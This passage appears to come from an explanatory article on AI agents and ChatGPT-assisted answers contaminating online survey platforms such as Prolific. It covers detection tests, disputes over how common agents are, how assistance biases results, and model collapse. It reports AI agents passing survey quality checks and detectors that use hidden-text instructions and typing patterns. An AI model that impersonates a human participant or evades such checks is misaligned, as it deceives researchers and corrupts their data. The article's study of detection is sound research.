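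Prolific's 100% Human Guarantee, which covers eligible studies published since 31 March 2026, also does not show how many agents the bot check misses. Prolific credits researchers with double the cost of any submission that the bot check rates Low, but gives no credit for Mixed results, a researcher's own suspicions or flags from other detectors. It therefore loses money on an agent that passes the identity and screening checks only if the bot check catches it. The guarantee gives the company a reason to keep agents off the platform and to avoid false flags.

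### The dispute over AI agents

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in 2025 that an AI agent could complete surveys and pass standard quality checks. Researchers at Prolific accept that finding but dispute that such agents are common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that getting through one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a managed platform, where the agent would need a verified identity and a believable record across many studies. Gordon co-wrote the reply, and Rothschild has advised Prolific. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

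According to Denison, new Prolific participants must record a live video selfie that matches their identity document, and existing ones must sometimes do so again at an hour's notice. Prolific also lets each participant take only one study at a time, which limits what an AI agent can earn. These measures make it hard to run many fake accounts, but they do less to stop a real person from passing the video check and then letting an agent answer the questions.

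*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) measured how common AI agents were among 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. Prolific's check, the study's main detection method, flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else. The flagged responses tended to be inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those of older scripted bots. When the researchers ran three AI chatbots through the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures.

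This may mean that capable AI agents were almost absent, or that some evaded the check and it caught only the crude bots. The study's six secondary behavioural indicators offer some protection against the second possibility, though an agent that imitates people well might pass those too.

Prolific funded the study, and two of its authors work there. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the study's claims because Prolific has not given outside researchers access to its checker. Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about Westwood, who withheld the code for his agent. Both objections have merit. Natalia Pinzón, who studies survey data integrity at the University of California, Davis, and was not involved, nonetheless called Gordon and colleagues' study "rigorous".

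Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on Prolific's tool. They tried 12 tests on 211 people surveyed in person, and kept the five that caught many AI agents but flagged very few of these people. The five included checking typing patterns and placing instructions in hidden text. Among the people surveyed in person, 2.4% were flagged by at least one of the five tests, compared with 6.0% of 200 Prolific participants and 41% of 100 Mechanical Turk participants.

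The 6% includes people who failed the tests honestly, and may include others who looked up an answer or pasted one from ChatGPT, so it doesn't estimate how many Prolific participants are agents. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant, but the samples were so small that the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to seven percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with Prolific's claim that agents are very rare on its platform, but far too imprecise to confirm a rate like 0.04%. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to keep monitoring platforms independently, and offer their tests as a template.

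### Ratings, choices and payment

Agents may be rare, but people do use ChatGPT for answers that neither check can assess properly. Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6% of assisted submissions involved bounded answers. Some of those submissions also involved free text, so the LLM check might still have flagged them. But if a participant asks ChatGPT only how much to trust the local council and then clicks 5, the LLM check does not apply, and the bot check records a person clicking. Sehgal and colleagues recommend extending Prolific's safeguards to bounded answers, but this will be difficult because a click provides much less behaviour to analyse than a typed paragraph.

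They also found that researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the rest. For 61 assisted submissions, the participant's chat with ChatGPT contained instructions that clearly prohibited AI. One participant withdrew, and researchers approved and paid for the other 60. These cases may not be typical, because they were identified only through bans that appeared in the chats. Even so, the absence of rejections among the 60 suggests that researchers rejected at most about 5% of such submissions.

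Most of these records predate the current checks and sanctions. Prolific had no LLM check for well over two of the roughly three years they cover, and it introduced the bot check only at the very end. Researchers who approved the 60 submissions may have had no sign that anything was wrong. Prolific now warns participants when it flags a submission and can restrict them after repeated flags, so breaking the rule may have consequences even when the researcher pays. But this can happen only if the researcher switched the check on and the participant used ChatGPT for a free-text answer.

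## What AI-written answers do to research and to AI training

Once a researcher approves a submission that includes ChatGPT's answers, those answers are in the dataset with everyone else's. The harm they do depends on how many there are and how much they differ from what the participants would have answered themselves.

### Better answers that are more alike

Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed around 800 Prolific participants for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), and 34% said they had used an LLM to help answer open-ended survey questions. The researchers had promised that admitting it would not affect anyone's eligibility for future studies. About a quarter of participants used LLMs sometimes and fewer than one in ten did so very frequently, according to Zulkey's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024).

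The 34% is a share of people, and it includes those who only wanted help with wording. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) separated the two kinds of use in another survey on Prolific. There, 6% of participants reported using AI to generate answers or pick multiple-choice options, 73% reported no use, and the remaining 21% used it for minor changes to their language. If Simone Zhang's participants were similar, most of the 34% were editing. Even editing can do some damage, since LLMs can change the meaning and voice of a text when they edit it lightly, according to research cited by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*

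Simone Zhang's team compared LLM-generated text with responses from three studies that ran before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The LLM text was more uniform and more positive, particularly when it described social groups. People wrote more concretely and with more emotion, and they used more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. Studies of prejudice need to capture that language, and they lose it when participants submit a chatbot's polite answers instead of their own. Janet Xu gives the example of a workplace survey on diversity, where AI-written answers could persuade an employer that discrimination is not a problem.

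As Xu and Malkin point out, this kind of comparison uses text that researchers generated. Participants who give ChatGPT their own opinion and ask it to tidy the sentences may produce something less uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues studied summaries that Prolific workers submitted. Those that their classifier labelled synthetic scored 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, against 27.1% for those it labelled human. On BERTScore, another measure of similarity, the scores were 91.4 and 87.4. The classifier itself may account for some of this difference, because a classifier trained to find text that resembles LLM output will tend to pick out texts that resemble one another.

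The synthetic summaries also kept more of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information (40.1%, compared with 31.2% for the human summaries), and keyword retention closely tracks human ratings of quality. The difference still appeared when the researchers identified LLM users by self-report or by the most conservative signs of use, so it does not depend on the classifier.

LLM use therefore helps customers who want good summaries but hurts researchers who want to know how people summarize, because it makes answers more alike than those people write unaided. In the same project, requests and hurdles reduced LLM use but did not detectably make the summaries more varied, perhaps because each lowered use by only a few percentage points.

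Good AI-written answers also mislead researchers who screen their data for quality. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* argues that careful, coherent responses, which researchers have treated as a sign of good data for two decades, are no longer a reliable one. The keystroke study by Asher, Gold and colleagues, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, supports this argument. The participants they identified as outsourcing their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so dropping the weakest performers would have left most of them in the data. The same people gave less consistent answers on questionnaire scales, where several items measure one trait, possibly because they gave the written tasks to a chatbot and clicked through the ratings without much thought.

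### How assistance dilutes an effect

Asher and colleagues analysed three Prolific studies from May to July 2025, with 928 participants. Their tool flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer, and they then checked by hand whether each flagged participant could have typed the final text. About 9% of participants had submitted answers consistent with AI assistance or other outsourcing, despite measures in the studies to deter it. These participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with someone else in the study, so some may have had another person answer for them. In Asher and colleagues' simulations, outsourcing at this level could shrink observed effects by 10% and raise the required sample size by up to 30%.

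A simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns people to read one of two messages, and the true difference between the groups' answers is 0.40 standard deviations. A share *p* of participants in each group lets ChatGPT answer, and ChatGPT's answers are the same on average whichever message the person saw. The assisted participants then show no effect, and the observed effect is

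observed effect = (1 − *p*) × true effect

With 10% assistance, an effect size of 0.40 falls to 0.36. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so the researcher needs 1 ÷ 0.9², or about 1.23, times as many people. The table applies this to a study that would need 200 participants if nobody used AI.

| Share of participants assisted | Observed effect | Participants needed |
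|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 200 |
| 1% | 0.396 | 204 |
| 9% | 0.364 | 242 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 247 |
| 35% | 0.26 | 473 |

Sehgal and colleagues found a 1% rate across all kinds of study, and at that rate four more participants make up for the loss. At 35%, roughly the rate in the 2023 summarizing task, the researcher needs more than twice the original number of participants.

The 9% row implies a sample 21% larger, less than Asher and colleagues' upper figure of 30%. If assisted participants also score differently from everyone else, they widen the spread of scores as well as diluting the effect, which makes any effect harder to detect. If the assisted 9% scored one standard deviation above the average of the rest, the study would need about 31% more people.

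### When assistance pushes a result in one direction

A larger sample makes up for dilution only if ChatGPT responds to both messages in the same way. If participants paste in the message along with the question, it may affect ChatGPT's answers. The observed effect then becomes a weighted average of the effect on people and the effect on ChatGPT. For example, if the message moved people's answers by 0.40 standard deviations and ChatGPT's by 1.2, the observed effect would rise from 0.40 to 0.48 when ChatGPT wrote 10% of the answers.

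The treatment can also change how many people use a chatbot. Suppose 12% of the group given a longer text use ChatGPT, compared with 6% of the other group. If assisted answers score 1.5 standard deviations higher, the largest gap that Asher and colleagues saw, the groups will differ by 0.09 standard deviations even if the text has no direct effect on the answers. Recruiting more people would only make this false effect look more certain.

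AI assistance also shifts survey estimates of an average or a percentage. The shift equals the assisted share multiplied by the gap between assisted and unassisted answers. Westwood and Samuel Frederick (2026) projected that 4.4% assistance could inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points, according to Sehgal and colleagues. If the inflation came only from mixing the two kinds of answers, ChatGPT's answers must have differed from people's by about 52 points. That is possible on a question where nearly every chatbot answer is the same, but it is a very large gap for a typical survey item. With the same gap and 1% assistance, the inflation would be about half a point.

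Westwood and Frederick based their 4.4% rate on an audit of typing speed and pasting on one platform. Rothschild and colleagues object that they published neither the questionnaire nor the details of their sampling and analysis, so nobody can tell whether the rate reflects AI use or the method. They add that the pair did not report trying to prevent or filter out AI assistance first, as a careful researcher would, and that the lack of such steps probably inflated the rate. These objections to the 4.4% are fair. The projection also depends on the gap between human and AI answers, which will vary from question to question.

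Zhang and colleagues measured such a shift directly by asking respondents, at the end of their survey across seven platforms, how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The Mechanical Turk sample averaged 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. On Prolific, where 6% failed, a 1.43-point gap between those who failed and those who passed would move the average by less than 0.1. This question is unusual, though, because people who use AI on surveys may sincerely think it acceptable, so removing their responses may also remove real opinions.

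Chatbots can distort comparisons between groups when one group uses them more than another. In Simone Zhang's survey, participants who were male, Black, Republican, college-educated or new to Prolific were more likely to report using AI. Veselovsky and colleagues cite research in which LLMs' multiple-choice answers best matched the opinions of liberal, wealthy people and favoured protecting the environment. If both patterns hold, chatbot use would make Republicans' views on climate change look closer to Democrats' than they are. In 55.1% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, ChatGPT supplied content for a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation.

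Researchers can also damage their findings by mistaking human participants for AI. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested that one of their own Prolific datasets might already contain bots. They based this on the pattern of response times, including how each one related to those before it. In a reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov reanalysed the data and compared them with an offline dataset from a similar task. He concluded that the suspicion was unfounded and that building a bot for a particular task would cost more than it could earn.

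In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team accepted that their markers could not establish the presence of bots. But they kept their warning and posted videos of bots performing three standard behavioural tasks. They made these bots by prompting alone, which weakens the argument that a bot costs too much to build. No evidence remains that bots had entered the dataset, and the exchange shows that excluding participants for odd response times could have removed genuine people and biased the results.

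Janet Xu thinks published studies probably already contain AI-generated answers, but that AI use is not widespread enough to require corrections or retractions. The calculations above broadly support her view for experiments with short, closed questions, but offer less support for it in studies whose main result comes from long written answers.

### Model collapse

AI developers have another reason to want human answers. A model trained on text from an earlier model can inherit that model's errors and lose some of the variety in human writing. Repeating the process can lead to model collapse, in which models lose both variety and accuracy.

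Shumailov and colleagues brought wide attention to model collapse with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well and produced more errors. Rare content tends to disappear first, because a finite sample often misses unusual cases and the next model is then not trained on them. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was much smaller.

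A normal distribution, or bell curve, shows the mechanism. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from one and fits a new bell curve using their average and their variance, the average squared distance from that average. They then draw 100 numbers from the fitted curve and fit again. Each sample's variance is 1% too small on average because it is measured around the sample's own average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%. Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100. That keeps the expected variance constant, but a typical run would still end near 36% of the original variance, while a few runs with very high variance would keep the average from falling.

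Now suppose that each round adds 100 new numbers and keeps all the old ones. In round *t*, the expected variance falls by only 1 ÷ (100*t*²), which is 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. These losses shrink so fast that the variance settles at about 98.4% of the original.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), a reply to the collapse argument, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that in linear regression, error keeps growing if each round's synthetic data replace the old data but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate. Their experiments with language models and with image and molecule generators showed the same contrast. Accumulation is the more realistic assumption, since developers rarely delete the human text they already have.

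Dohmatob and colleagues are less optimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which shows mathematically that, for regression models, synthetic data making up as little as 1% of a training set can prevent larger datasets from improving performance. This result doesn't depend on repeated rounds of training, so it applies more directly to a single contaminated purchase of human data. The averages in the previous section behave similarly. If 1% of answers come from ChatGPT and differ from people's by half a standard deviation, the average is off by 0.005 standard deviations however many answers the researcher buys. This bias is larger than ordinary sampling error only when there are more than 40,000 answers.

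Whether this kind of plateau counts as "collapse" depends partly on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), some of which conflict. The term can refer to a model that becomes useless or to one that improves more slowly than it would have on human data alone. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as discarding the real data in every round. A small share of ChatGPT answers in Prolific data could plausibly slow a model's improvement, but later models would gradually become useless only if developers repeatedly retrained on such data and discarded their earlier data.

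### When the human data are meant to correct the model

Paid human data make up a small part of a language model's training data, but developers often use them where independence from existing models matters most. One example is preference labelling, in which a person picks the better of two chatbot replies and the developer trains the model to produce more replies like the preferred one. If the person asks ChatGPT which reply to pick, the developer is paying for ChatGPT's judgement instead of a human's.

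Suppose that 60% of people prefer a short, blunt reply and ChatGPT always prefers a longer one. If ChatGPT makes 10% of the choices in a study, the recorded share for the blunt reply falls to 54%. At 20% it falls to 48%, and a developer using the data would conclude that most people prefer the longer reply. The developer's new model would then learn ChatGPT's preference, recorded as a human one. Choices between replies are bounded answers, which Prolific's LLM check does not cover.

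AI-written answers also distort human baselines. Developers compare a model's score on a test with the score of people they have paid to take it. If people get 70% of the questions right on their own and ChatGPT gets 90%, then using ChatGPT for 10% of the answers raises the apparent human score to 72%, which makes the model's lead look smaller than it is. On a task where ChatGPT does worse than people, using it would lower the human score and make the model look better by comparison.

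Velutharambath and colleagues found some evidence that AI-written answers reach people who build and test models. Between August 2025 and March 2026 they surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in natural language processing, the field that develops language technology. Of these, 100 had paid online workers for free-text answers, 58 of them to evaluate the output of models and 38 to train models. Forty-four of the 100 reported seeing LLM use in their data, as did 60% of those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing.

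These figures count researchers who believed they had seen LLM use at least once, so they don't show what share of answers were AI-written. The researchers' most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, and both can mislead. People who consider LLM use a problem were also more likely to take the survey. About half of the 100 respondents had used Prolific and about half Mechanical Turk, but there is no breakdown of the suspected answers by platform.

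Of the 44 researchers, 25 excluded at least some of the answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis, and six included them without any special treatment. (Some did more than one of these.) AI-written answers could enter a training set if researchers include them this way, but Velutharambath and colleagues do not report whether those six were training models, so the survey does not show how much of this text has reached AI systems.

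In written comments on the wider effects, 12 of 127 respondents raised the risk of training future systems on synthetic data. Three said this was particularly harmful for languages with little text available. Developers working in those languages have less existing human writing to dilute any AI-written text, and more reason to pay people for new text.
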